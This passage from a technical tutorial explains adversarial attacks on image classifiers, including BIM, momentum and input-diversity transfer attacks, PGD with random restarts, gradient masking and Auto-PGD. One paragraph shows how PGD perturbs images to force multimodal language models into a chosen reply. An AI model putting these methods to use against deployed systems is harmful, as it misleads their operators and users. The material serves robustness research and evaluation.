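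Kurakin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give exact accuracies for these smaller budgets on the same 50,000 images:

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

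Repeating the step towards the least likely class reduced accuracy from 29.5% to 0.7% at ε = 16, but BIM was hardly better than a single step. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so BIM failed to find many adversarial examples within its budget.

In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, BIM failed to fool the model on about a third of the images that the model had originally classified correctly. Other experiments suggest that this is not typical of BIM. When Dong and colleagues ran ten steps of BIM at ε = 16 on 1,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, the attack fooled the model on all of them.

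The cause of the difference is unclear, but the top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses, is a clue. Under BIM it was 28.8% at ε = 16, only three points above the ordinary accuracy. The attack therefore usually either pushed the true class out of the top five or left it in first place. One possible reason is that the gradient was zero or nearly useless on the images the model still classified correctly.

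### Iterative attacks often transfer worse

To find out which attacks transfer best, Kurakin and colleagues used four networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They used each network to compute attacks on 1,000 images at ε = 16, kept the attacks that fooled the network used to compute them (the source), and measured how many also fooled each of the other three.

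On average, 54% of the successful FGSM attacks transferred to other models, compared with 39% for BIM and 12% for the iterative least-likely-class method, which was the most effective against the source model.

FGSM's advantage is smaller than these percentages suggest for an attacker who cannot choose which images to use, because FGSM fools the source model less often. Across all 1,000 images, the target models misclassified an average of 51% after FGSM, 46% after BIM and 31% after the least-likely-class method, which still ranked last. These figures include images that the targets would have misclassified anyway.

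Raising the perturbation budget ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of attacks that fooled the source model by less than 1%, but increased the number that transferred by more than 20%. An attacker without access to the target therefore has a reason to use a larger perturbation than it needs to fool the source model.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods may overfit to the source network's weights, although they did not test this. Dong and colleagues compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, where the source model corresponds to the training data and transfer to other models corresponds to performance on new data. In their account, FGSM underfits because its linear approximation is poor, while BIM overfits because it reaches a local maximum of the source model's loss that other models do not share.

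Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps from one to ten and found that BIM's success against other models gradually fell as the number rose. Overfitting could explain this, but so could the size of the perturbation. With α = ε/T, any pixel that reverses direction during the attack finishes short of its limit, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. BIM's perturbation is therefore often smaller, and smaller perturbations transfer less well.

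Attacks on several source models at once provide better evidence for overfitting. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combined model, and tested the result on a fourth. BIM now transferred better than FGSM in all four combinations. With Inception v3 as the unseen target, BIM succeeded on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. BIM cannot produce a larger perturbation than an unclipped FGSM step, so size does not explain this advantage. An attack on several models is less able to exploit the peculiarities of any one of them, much as more training data reduces overfitting.

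Even with a single source network, BIM sometimes transfers better than FGSM. It did so in two of the twelve pairings when Dong and colleagues tested transfer between four normally trained networks.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' own remedy is momentum, a standard technique for training networks. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total, g, and follows the signs of that:

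g_{k+1} = μg_k + ∇ₓL(x_k, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x_k, y)‖₁

x_{k+1} = x_k + α sign(g_{k+1})

The total starts at zero. Gradients can vary greatly in size between steps, so the attack divides each one by its ℓ1 norm to give them equal weight. The decay factor μ controls how much of the previous total the attack keeps. At μ = 0 the method is BIM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the normalised gradients so far. Dong and colleagues tried values between 0 and 2 and found that the attack transferred best at about 1. They named it MI-FGSM, for momentum iterative FGSM.

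For example, suppose one pixel's normalised gradient entries over four steps are 4, −1, 3 and −2, in some small unit. BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 4, 3, 6 and 4, which are all positive, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up four times. Brief reversals in the gradient don't change the pixel's direction as long as the total from earlier steps outweighs them.

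At ε = 16, attacks computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images with FGSM, 22.8% with BIM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. BIM and MI-FGSM both fooled Inception v3 itself every time, so adding momentum did not weaken the attack on the source model. With momentum, success against other models also stayed high as the number of steps increased, avoiding most of the decline seen with BIM.

Dong and colleagues also confirmed that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They think this helps the attack escape peaks that only the source model has, but they acknowledge that steadier updates also make the perturbation larger in the ℓ2 norm, which may itself help. The pixel in the example shows both effects, since MI-FGSM moved it four steps and BIM left it unchanged. Both explanations could be right, and these results do not distinguish between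 them.

Momentum also works well when an attack uses several source models at once. Attacks on three networks together fooled an unseen Inception v3 on 87.9% of images. Against three networks trained to resist transferred attacks, MI-FGSM with six source models succeeded on only 23% to 40% of images, but this was at least twice BIM's rate. Versions of MI-FGSM won both attack contests in the 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

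### Random resizing

Training programs commonly reduce overfitting by randomly altering the training images. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied the same idea to attacks. At each step of their method, DI-FGSM, the attacker does the following:

1. With probability p, enlarge the current 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 329 pixels, and place it at a random position within a black 330-pixel square. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.
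2. Compute the loss on the result.
3. Use backpropagation to carry the gradient back through the resizing to the pixels of the unresized image.
4. Move and clip those pixels as in BIM.

The attacker discards the resized copy after each step, so the final adversarial image has its normal size and position. Resizing changes which pixels line up with the network's filters, so successive steps do less to strengthen a pattern that works only at one exact alignment. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the images, but attacks that used resizing and padding transferred best.

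The method can also use momentum, by adding the gradient computed on the resized image to the running total. The table gives success rates for attacks computed on Inception v3 with ε = 15 and p = 0.5. The test used 5,000 images that every network had classified correctly. The last column is for a network trained to resist transferred attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2, trained to resist attacks |
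|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| DI-FGSM | 99.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| Both together | 99.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Resizing more than doubled BIM's success rate against the three ordinary targets, and adding momentum raised the rate to at least four times BIM's. Every method did poorly against the network trained to resist attacks.

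Extra steps also stopped being harmful with DI-FGSM. When Xie and colleagues attacked several source models together, increasing the number of steps from 15 to 31 improved results against both the source models and the unseen ones. Raising p, the probability of transforming the image at each step, increased transfer but lowered success on the source models, because the attack used the unaltered image less often. They recommend p = 1 against a completely unfamiliar model and a moderate value when the target may resemble one of the source models.

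Against models from the 2017 competition, the combined attack succeeded on 73.0% of images on average, compared with 66.4% for MI-FGSM. These averages understate the improvement in transfer, because three of the six models were among those used to compute the attack. Against the three defence entries, the averages were 51.4% and 35.7%. The largest gain was against a defence that itself used random resizing and padding, but the combined attack also did better than MI-FGSM against the two that used other methods.

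DI-FGSM resembles expectation over transformation, but it uses only one random view per step instead of averaging over several. Xie and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to fool other models rather than to make the adversarial image survive resizing.

### Transfer attacks in 2026

Researchers have since published more than a hundred transfer attacks, often with incompatible tests. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran them under the same conditions, with 1,000 images, ε = 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. Most attacks used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the source. The other twelve models were three convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences.

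Their published averages include the source model, which raises the averages of attacks that overfit to it. BIM, for example, averages 27.7% with the source model and 21.7% without it. The last column below excludes the source model.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Average over the other 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
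| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

The first four attacks are in the same order as in 2018, so the old findings hold on newer networks. OPS, the best attack in the benchmark, combines many image transformations with random perturbations of the image. It is much more successful against transformers, which the older attacks seldom fool.

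The success rates count every wrong answer, including any that the model would have given without an attack. This probably explains why the first four methods all score between 39.7% and 41.4% against an adversarially trained model. Even OPS reaches only 60.9% against that model.

Wang and colleagues warn that some newer attacks look good only because their designers compared them with weak alternatives. For example, several momentum methods published after 2021 did worse in the benchmark than an older one that also uses gradients from points near the current image. Attacks generally transferred better if they searched for broad regions of high loss instead of narrow peaks. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a small difference between two models can move a narrow peak away from the adversarial image but is less likely to move a broad region away from it.

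Comparisons can also be unfair when attacks use different amounts of computation. DI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, while many of its successors average the gradients of several transformed copies of the input. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, treat each transformation followed by the source network as a slightly different source model. Averaging over many transformations therefore resembles attacking several models at once, although they all share the same weights. Using more copies adds more of these implicit models but also requires more gradients, so Liu and colleagues argue for comparing methods with the same number of copies.

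The choice of transformation matters too. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, shift the corners of the image at random, as if the camera had moved. Attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled ConViT, a vision transformer, on 13.7% of images with momentum alone and on 49.3% with the perspective changes. More flexible distortions, which can stretch the image like rubber, reached only 23.0% and 37.5%, so greater variety does not always help. The researchers suspect these distortions disrupt the gradient's direction.

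A more radical option is to optimise a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) encodes the image with part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, alters the code, and decodes it into a new image. Changes made this way tend to be smooth. With ResNet-50 as the source, the attack fooled a vision transformer on 71.3% of images, compared with 15.7% for a recent momentum attack. The comparison is not quite equal, because Latent Transfer Attack uses 150 steps with four random views per step, and it penalises pixel changes above ε without forbidding them.

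The benefits of momentum and resizing also depend on the source model and the task. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing can make transfer worse when the source model is robust. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) tested attacks on segmentation models, which label every pixel, and found that momentum worked well between similar convolutional networks but helped less reliably against transformers.

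Segmentation creates an additional problem for attacks that move parts of the image. If the attacker rotates a street scene but not its map of correct labels, the loss compares a pixel of road with the label for a tree or a car, and the gradient is wrong. Liang and Pun (2026) apply the same movement to the labels in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*. On street scenes, this lowered the models' average segmentation score under attack from 24.5 to 11.3 out of 100. One attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image had left even its own source model with a score of 38.6, and aligning the labels lowered that score to 3.9.

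## Projected gradient descent: random starts and restarts

BIM starts every attack at the original image, so a second run repeats the first exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form Mądry and colleagues made standard in 2017, instead starts at a random point within the budget, so the attacker can run it many times and keep the best result.

The attack works as follows:

1. Choose a random point x₀ in the allowed set, which contains every valid image within ε of the original.
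2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, ∇ₓL(x_k, y).
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, move it to the nearest point inside. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows, and keep the result with the highest loss.

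Under an ℓ∞ limit, one step is

x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + α sign(∇ₓL(x_k, y)))

Projected gradient descent is a standard method for minimising a function under constraints. The attack uses it to minimise the negative of the loss, which increases the loss.

Keeping the run with the highest loss makes sense when the goal is to maximise the loss, but it can miss a successful attack when the goal is a wrong label. Suppose one run on a ten-class model leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.30 and every other class with less. The loss is 1.20 and the predicted label is still correct. Another run leaves the correct class at 0.41 and raises a wrong class to 0.50, which gives a lower loss of 0.89 but a wrong label. Someone measuring robust accuracy should therefore count the image as vulnerable if any run changes the label.

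*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the PGD iteration with the gradient computed at the current point, but the formula printed by Mądry and colleagues has the original image x there instead. With that formula, the gradient would be the same at every step, so with enough steps every run would end where FGSM does. Their runs ended at many different points and did more damage than FGSM, so they cannot have used the formula as printed.

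### Projection, step size and the random start

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection is the same clipping that BIM uses. Applied to each entry of the perturbation δ, it is

δ_i ← max(−ε, min(ε, δ_i))

ℓ∞ PGD is therefore BIM with a random start. In the code for MadryLab's *MNIST challenge* (2017), a public contest to fool an adversarially trained network, a single setting decides whether the attack begins at the original image or at a random point near it. In an early version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues called the iteration FGSM^k and credited it to Kurakin and colleagues. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, note that people often treat BIM and PGD as identical despite the different starting points. A reader who finds "PGD" in a paper should therefore check whether the attack used random starts, and how many.

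Under an ℓ2 limit, the allowed perturbations form a ball. The nearest point in the ball to a point outside it lies on the straight line to the centre, so the projection shortens the perturbation without changing its direction:

δ ← δ × min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has an ℓ2 length of 0.5. If the budget is 0.25, the ℓ2 projection halves both entries and gives (0.15, 0.2), while the ℓ∞ projection gives (0.25, 0.25), which points in a different direction.

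The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. For ℓ∞, both conditions are limits on individual pixels, so clipping to one and then the other gives the exact projection. For ℓ2, rescaling and then clipping gives an allowed image, because clipping never moves a pixel farther from its original value. However, that image may not be the nearest allowed one.

The norm also determines the step. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe PGD as projected steepest ascent. As in the one-step attacks, the best direction is the sign of the gradient under ℓ∞ and the gradient itself under ℓ2. Mądry and colleagues rescale the ℓ2 gradient to a fixed length, which makes the step size easier to choose:

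δ ← Π(δ + α ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂)

A random start makes step size more important. A pixel that starts at one edge of its range may need to travel 2ε to reach the other edge, twice as far as in BIM. To test their networks at different budgets, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. These steps can move a pixel up to 2.5ε in total, more than enough to cross the range. Their training attack on CIFAR-10 used only seven steps of two brightness levels each, with a budget of eight levels. In that attack, a pixel that starts more than six levels below its original value can't reach the upper limit. Ignoring pixels near black or white, this applies to one pixel in eight.

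For ℓ∞, a random start changes each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. For ℓ2, the attacker draws a random direction and then a length. If the starting points are drawn uniformly from the ℓ2 ball, nearly all of them lie close to its surface when each input has many values. With 3,072 values, about 95% of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius, so such a start is typically almost ε away from the original input before the first gradient step.

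### One random start can do worse than BIM

In the two-pixel example, where L(u, v) = u + 0.2v − 2uv, BIM went from (0, 0) to the best corner, (1, −1), with a loss of 2.8. Suppose that PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.6) and uses the same step size of 0.25:

| Step | (u, v) | Loss | Gradient at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.22 | (−0.2, 1.2) |
| 1 | (−0.75, 0.85) | 0.695 | (−0.7, 1.7) |
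| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1.2 | (−1, 2.2) |

The run is now stuck in the corner described earlier, with a loss of 1.2, less than half of what BIM reached.

For very small steps, starting points above the line v = u + 0.4 end at (−1, 1), and those below it end at (1, −1). The region above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1.6, which covers 32% of the square. A single random start therefore misses the best corner 32% of the time, and its average final loss is about 2.29. Two starts both miss it 10% of the time, and five all miss it 0.3% of the time.

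BIM happened to start on the right side of the line, but on an image where it starts on the wrong side, it would fail every time. PGD benefits from keeping the best of several runs rather than from the randomness of any single run.

If one random start succeeds with probability q, at least one of N starts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Twenty starts raise a 5% chance to 64%, but a 0.1% chance only to 2%. Restarts therefore help most with images where a reasonable fraction of starting points lead to a wrong label.

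A random start also avoids flat points. The gradient of L(u, v) is zero at (0.1, 0.5), so an attack that began there would never move. That point is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Haldar and Song note that adding random noise lets gradient methods escape saddle points almost surely. They also prove that an idealised PGD, with infinitely small steps and an artificial push away from saddles, finds the best perturbation when the loss meets certain smoothness conditions. However, at the end point they check only the conditions for a *local* maximum, and (−1, 1) in the two-pixel example is also a local maximum.

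### The attack as half of a training problem

Mądry and colleagues intended PGD for training networks as well as testing them. In their min-max problem, PGD handles the inner maximisation, while the outer minimisation adjusts the weights. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and updates the weights as usual.

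This procedure ignores how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this if the program has found the single worst perturbation. In that case, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient with that perturbation held fixed.

The earlier logistic regression with four inputs provides a check. There the worst change at ε = 0.15 lowers the score by 0.15‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

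log(1 + e^(−(w·x + b − 0.15‖w‖₁)))

Its derivative with respect to the weights is −(1 − P′)(x − 0.15 sign(w)), where P′ ≈ 0.45 is the probability of the correct class after the attack. The vector x − 0.15 sign(w) is the FGSM image, (0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.45), so the derivative equals the gradient that ordinary training would compute on that image.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but the loss of a network with ReLUs isn't smooth, and PGD may not find the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues instead rely on experiments in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. They used only one random start per image in each pass through the data, since every image would get a new start in the next pass.

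"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a small value of the min-max objective as a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network. This is correct for one image, because a maximum loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 rules out a wrong label. But the loss PGD finds may be below the true maximum, so a small measured value doesn't provide the guarantee.

A low average loss on training images can also be a poor guide to performance on new ones. Under a seven-step attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, their wider network had an average loss of 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class. Under the same attack, it classified only 50.0% of the test images correctly. Even with a perfect inner maximisation, a network can memorise how to resist attacks on its training images.

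Network size also affected adversarial training. Very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD learned to give every image the same label, although networks of the same size became accurate classifiers with ordinary training.

### A hundred thousand starts

Adversarial training needs an attack that comes close to the maximum loss within the budget. There was little reason to expect this from PGD, because a deep network's loss can have many local maxima there and a gradient method climbs toward whichever one it starts near. To examine these maxima, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 uniformly random starting points until the loss stopped rising. They did this for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and plotted the results for five images from each dataset.

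For each image and network, the final losses formed a tight group with no extreme outliers, but the runs ended at different points. The perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another and about as far apart as two random points in the allowed set. On a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, while the largest possible perturbation has a length of 1.74. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point, which suggests that the maxima are separate peaks.

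Adversarial training lowered all the loss peaks. In one plotted CIFAR-10 example, the loss on the adversarially trained network stayed below 0.4 in all 20 runs. This is under the log 2 threshold, so every run failed. The losses on the ordinary network in the paper's CIFAR-10 plots are in the tens.

Some of the maxima lay in directions that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. FGSM would not have moved in these directions, because its linear approximation predicted a fall in the loss. In a separate comparison on five images, FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster close to the original, but PGD always reached a higher loss at the edge of the budget.

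### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the tight grouping that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find significantly better maxima than PGD. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every such first-order attack, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They compared this to cryptography, where a system is considered secure if no attacker can break it with a feasible amount of computation.

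The comparison with cryptography is generous. Cryptographers usually base their claims on a specific mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently, while the main evidence for this conjecture is that different runs of PGD give similar results. Those runs all followed the same loss with the same kind of step, so a weakness in either would affect every run.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist, and argue that first-order methods would struggle to find them. Even 100,000 starts cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose an attack reaches one of these maxima only if 20 particular input values out of 3,072 each start in the correct half of their range. A random start has about a one in a million chance of doing this, so there is a 91% chance that all 100,000 starts miss it. A different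 search method might find that maximum easily.

Two runs with similar losses can also end in different labels. If an image is close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can decide whether the attack succeeds. This may be why restarts lowered measured accuracy in the paper's tests even though the final losses were so close.

Among other attacks, the same paper reports one that replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the logits of the correct and incorrect classes. With 30 steps, it left the CIFAR-10 network with 46.8% accuracy, one percentage point higher than 20 steps on cross-entropy. This agrees with the conjecture but is a limited test, since the attack still used PGD to search for adversarial examples.

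The public contest was a better test because outsiders could submit any attack. PGD with 50 restarts of 100 steps each cut the contest network's accuracy on MNIST to 89.62%. By August 2021, the best attack on MadryLab's leaderboard had cut it to 88.00%. PGD was therefore still close to the best known attack on this network after nearly four years, although researchers found larger gaps on other models.

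### What each extra gradient achieved in 2017

The table shows the main white-box results for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. The third column gives the number of forward and backward pass pairs per image.

| Data and budget | Attack | Pass pairs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
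| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM, which uses one gradient, reduced accuracy by 31.2 points. Going from one gradient to seven reduced it by another 6.1 points, about one point per gradient, and the next 13 gradients reduced it by 4.2 points, about a third of a point each. On MNIST, FGSM reduced accuracy by only 3.2 points. Increasing the number of 100-step runs from one to 20 required 1,900 more gradients and reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. These figures are historical, and the accuracies on both datasets are upper bounds on the networks' true robustness.

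Finding the last 2.5 points takes a lot of computation, but they matter to anyone measuring robustness. They correspond to about 250 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, which the network classified correctly in one run of the attack but misclassified in another. The contest networks show a similar effect. On MNIST, increasing the number of runs from one to 50 lowered accuracy from 92.52% to 89.62%. In MadryLab's *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), using ten runs of 20 steps instead of one run lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21%.

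An evaluator can avoid some of this computation by restarting only on images that are still classified correctly. This saves the most on ordinary networks. When trained normally, Mądry and colleagues' wider CIFAR-10 network had 3.5% accuracy after one 20-step run, so a second run would need to attack only 35 of every 1,000 images. The saving is smaller for a robust network, where almost half the images may need every run.

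A random start helps less when the attacker can take only one step. Mądry and colleagues tested a version of FGSM that makes a small random change to the image before computing the gradient. It reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 25.1%, compared with 32.7% for plain FGSM. Against the adversarially trained network, it was weaker than plain FGSM, reducing accuracy to 60.3% rather than 56.1%. This is possibly because adversarial training makes the loss closer to linear around each image, so the original gradient already gives a good direction and the random change wastes part of the perturbation budget.

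PGD also transferred better in Mądry and colleagues' experiments than BIM did in Kurakin and colleagues' tests on ImageNet. Attacks computed on an ordinary wide network reduced an ordinary narrow network's accuracy to 27.6% with FGSM and 1.4% with seven-step PGD. The two networks differed mainly in width, and this similarity makes transfer easier. The step size may have helped too, since seven steps of two levels let most pixels reach the eight-level limit even if they sometimes reverse direction.

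### Inputs and models that PGD can attack

PGD needs an input that can change by small amounts and a loss whose gradient shows which changes help. Pixels are close enough to continuous, although the attacker has to check that the result still works after rounding to whole brightness levels. Text is harder to attack this way because a small step from one word along the gradient doesn't land on another word. Flat regions of the loss are a more serious problem than the sharp corners in a ReLU network, which cause little trouble because an attack almost never lands exactly on one.

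Mądry and colleagues found such regions in their own MNIST network. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, and each of those acted on one pixel at a time as ReLU(ax − b) for some constants a and b. The output and its gradient are both zero until the pixel is bright enough. This gives real protection under the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, because an attack can't brighten a sufficiently dark pixel enough to reach the threshold.

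An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can concentrate the change on a few pixels and push them over the threshold, but a zero gradient doesn't show which pixels to choose. PGD failed to find adversarial examples for this network even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, a change large enough to alter which digit a person sees. An attack that used only the network's predicted labels showed that the network was much less robust than the PGD results implied. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the threshold filters had masked the gradient.

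Researchers have more recently applied PGD to multimodal models, which take an image together with text and reply in text. The attacker leaves the words of the prompt alone and changes the pixels. A typical targeted attack chooses a reply t₁, …, t_n, made up of n tokens (words or parts of words), and minimises

−Σ_j log p(t_j | x + δ, prompt, t₁, …, t_{j−1})

The loss is the cross-entropy summed over the tokens of the chosen reply. Backpropagation carries its gradient through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, and the steps and projections are the same as for a classifier. Each gradient takes far more compute, though, because every pass goes through a much larger model.

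## When projected gradient descent misses an attack

When PGD fails to change a label, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the search missed one. The search usually fails because the step size is wrong, the attack uses too few steps or restarts, the loss gradient has shrunk to zero, or part of the model has no usable gradient.

### Steps that never settle

Under an ℓ∞ limit, every step moves a pixel by α, even if the pixel is already close to its best value. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel has changed by 0.3, and the attack starts at 0 with α = 0.25. The pixel moves to 0.25, overshoots to 0.5, and then alternates between the two, so extra steps bring it no closer to 0.3. With α = 0.01, the pixel would reach the peak after 30 steps, but a 20-step attack would stop at 0.2.

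Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small step sizes, and those didn't give better final results. A large number of steps is therefore poor evidence of a strong attack.

Restarts help when a run reaches the wrong local maximum, as in the two-pixel example, but they don't fix a fault in the step size or the loss, because every run uses the same step size and loss.

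### A confident model can have a zero gradient

The cross-entropy gradient multiplies the slope of each logit by a factor that is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the right answer. A tiny gradient usually doesn't weaken an attack under an ℓ∞ limit, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. But if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, the step is also zero and the input doesn't change.

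For example, the cat photograph described earlier had logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Multiplying all the model's logits by 200 doesn't change its label for any image. But this photograph's logits become 400, 200 and 0, and the probability of dog falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision numbers, a common format for neural networks, can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability of cat as 1, the others as 0, and the gradient as 0.

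Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left the network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while a set of more varied attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made ordinary PGD much more effective.

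### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, or APGD, to adjust its own step size, so that the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with α = 2ε, the full width of a pixel's range. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step is

z = Π(x_k + α sign(∇ₓL(x_k, y)))

x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

Ordinary PGD would move to z. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move, which is a form of momentum. The first step has no previous move, so it goes all the way to z.

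The attack decides whether to halve α at a series of checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval after that is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a 100-step attack, the checkpoints are therefore at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves α if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
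- The attack kept α unchanged at the last checkpoint, and its best loss hasn't improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. An attack that repeatedly climbs for three steps and falls back on the fourth can meet the 75% standard without making net progress. Whenever Auto-PGD halves α, it also restarts from the best point it has found. It therefore searches widely at first and later more closely around its best result.

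The two-pixel example, L(u, v) = u + 0.2v − 2uv, shows what the momentum formula can do even before α changes. From (0, 0) with α = 2, ordinary PGD jumps to (1, 1), then to (−1, −1), and alternates between these corners forever. The loss is negative at both. Auto-PGD takes this path with the same α:

| Step | (u, v) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.8 |
| 2 | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.425 |
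| 3 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.169 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.9 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 2.8 |

Auto-PGD moves only part of the way to z, so it lands between the two corners. At step 3 it follows the gradient by raising u and lowering v, and it reaches the best corner two steps later.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where a large fixed step of 2ε worked best.

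### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Carlini and Wagner's loss, −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i, avoids softmax and is positive exactly when the label is wrong. It still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divided it by another difference between logits. The result is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the numerator and denominator by that number, so it cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference.

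For the cat photograph, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 when the logits are scaled up to 400, 200 and 0. The DLR slope for the pixel in the earlier example is also the same at both scales, 3.25, while the cross-entropy slope falls from 2.23 to 0.

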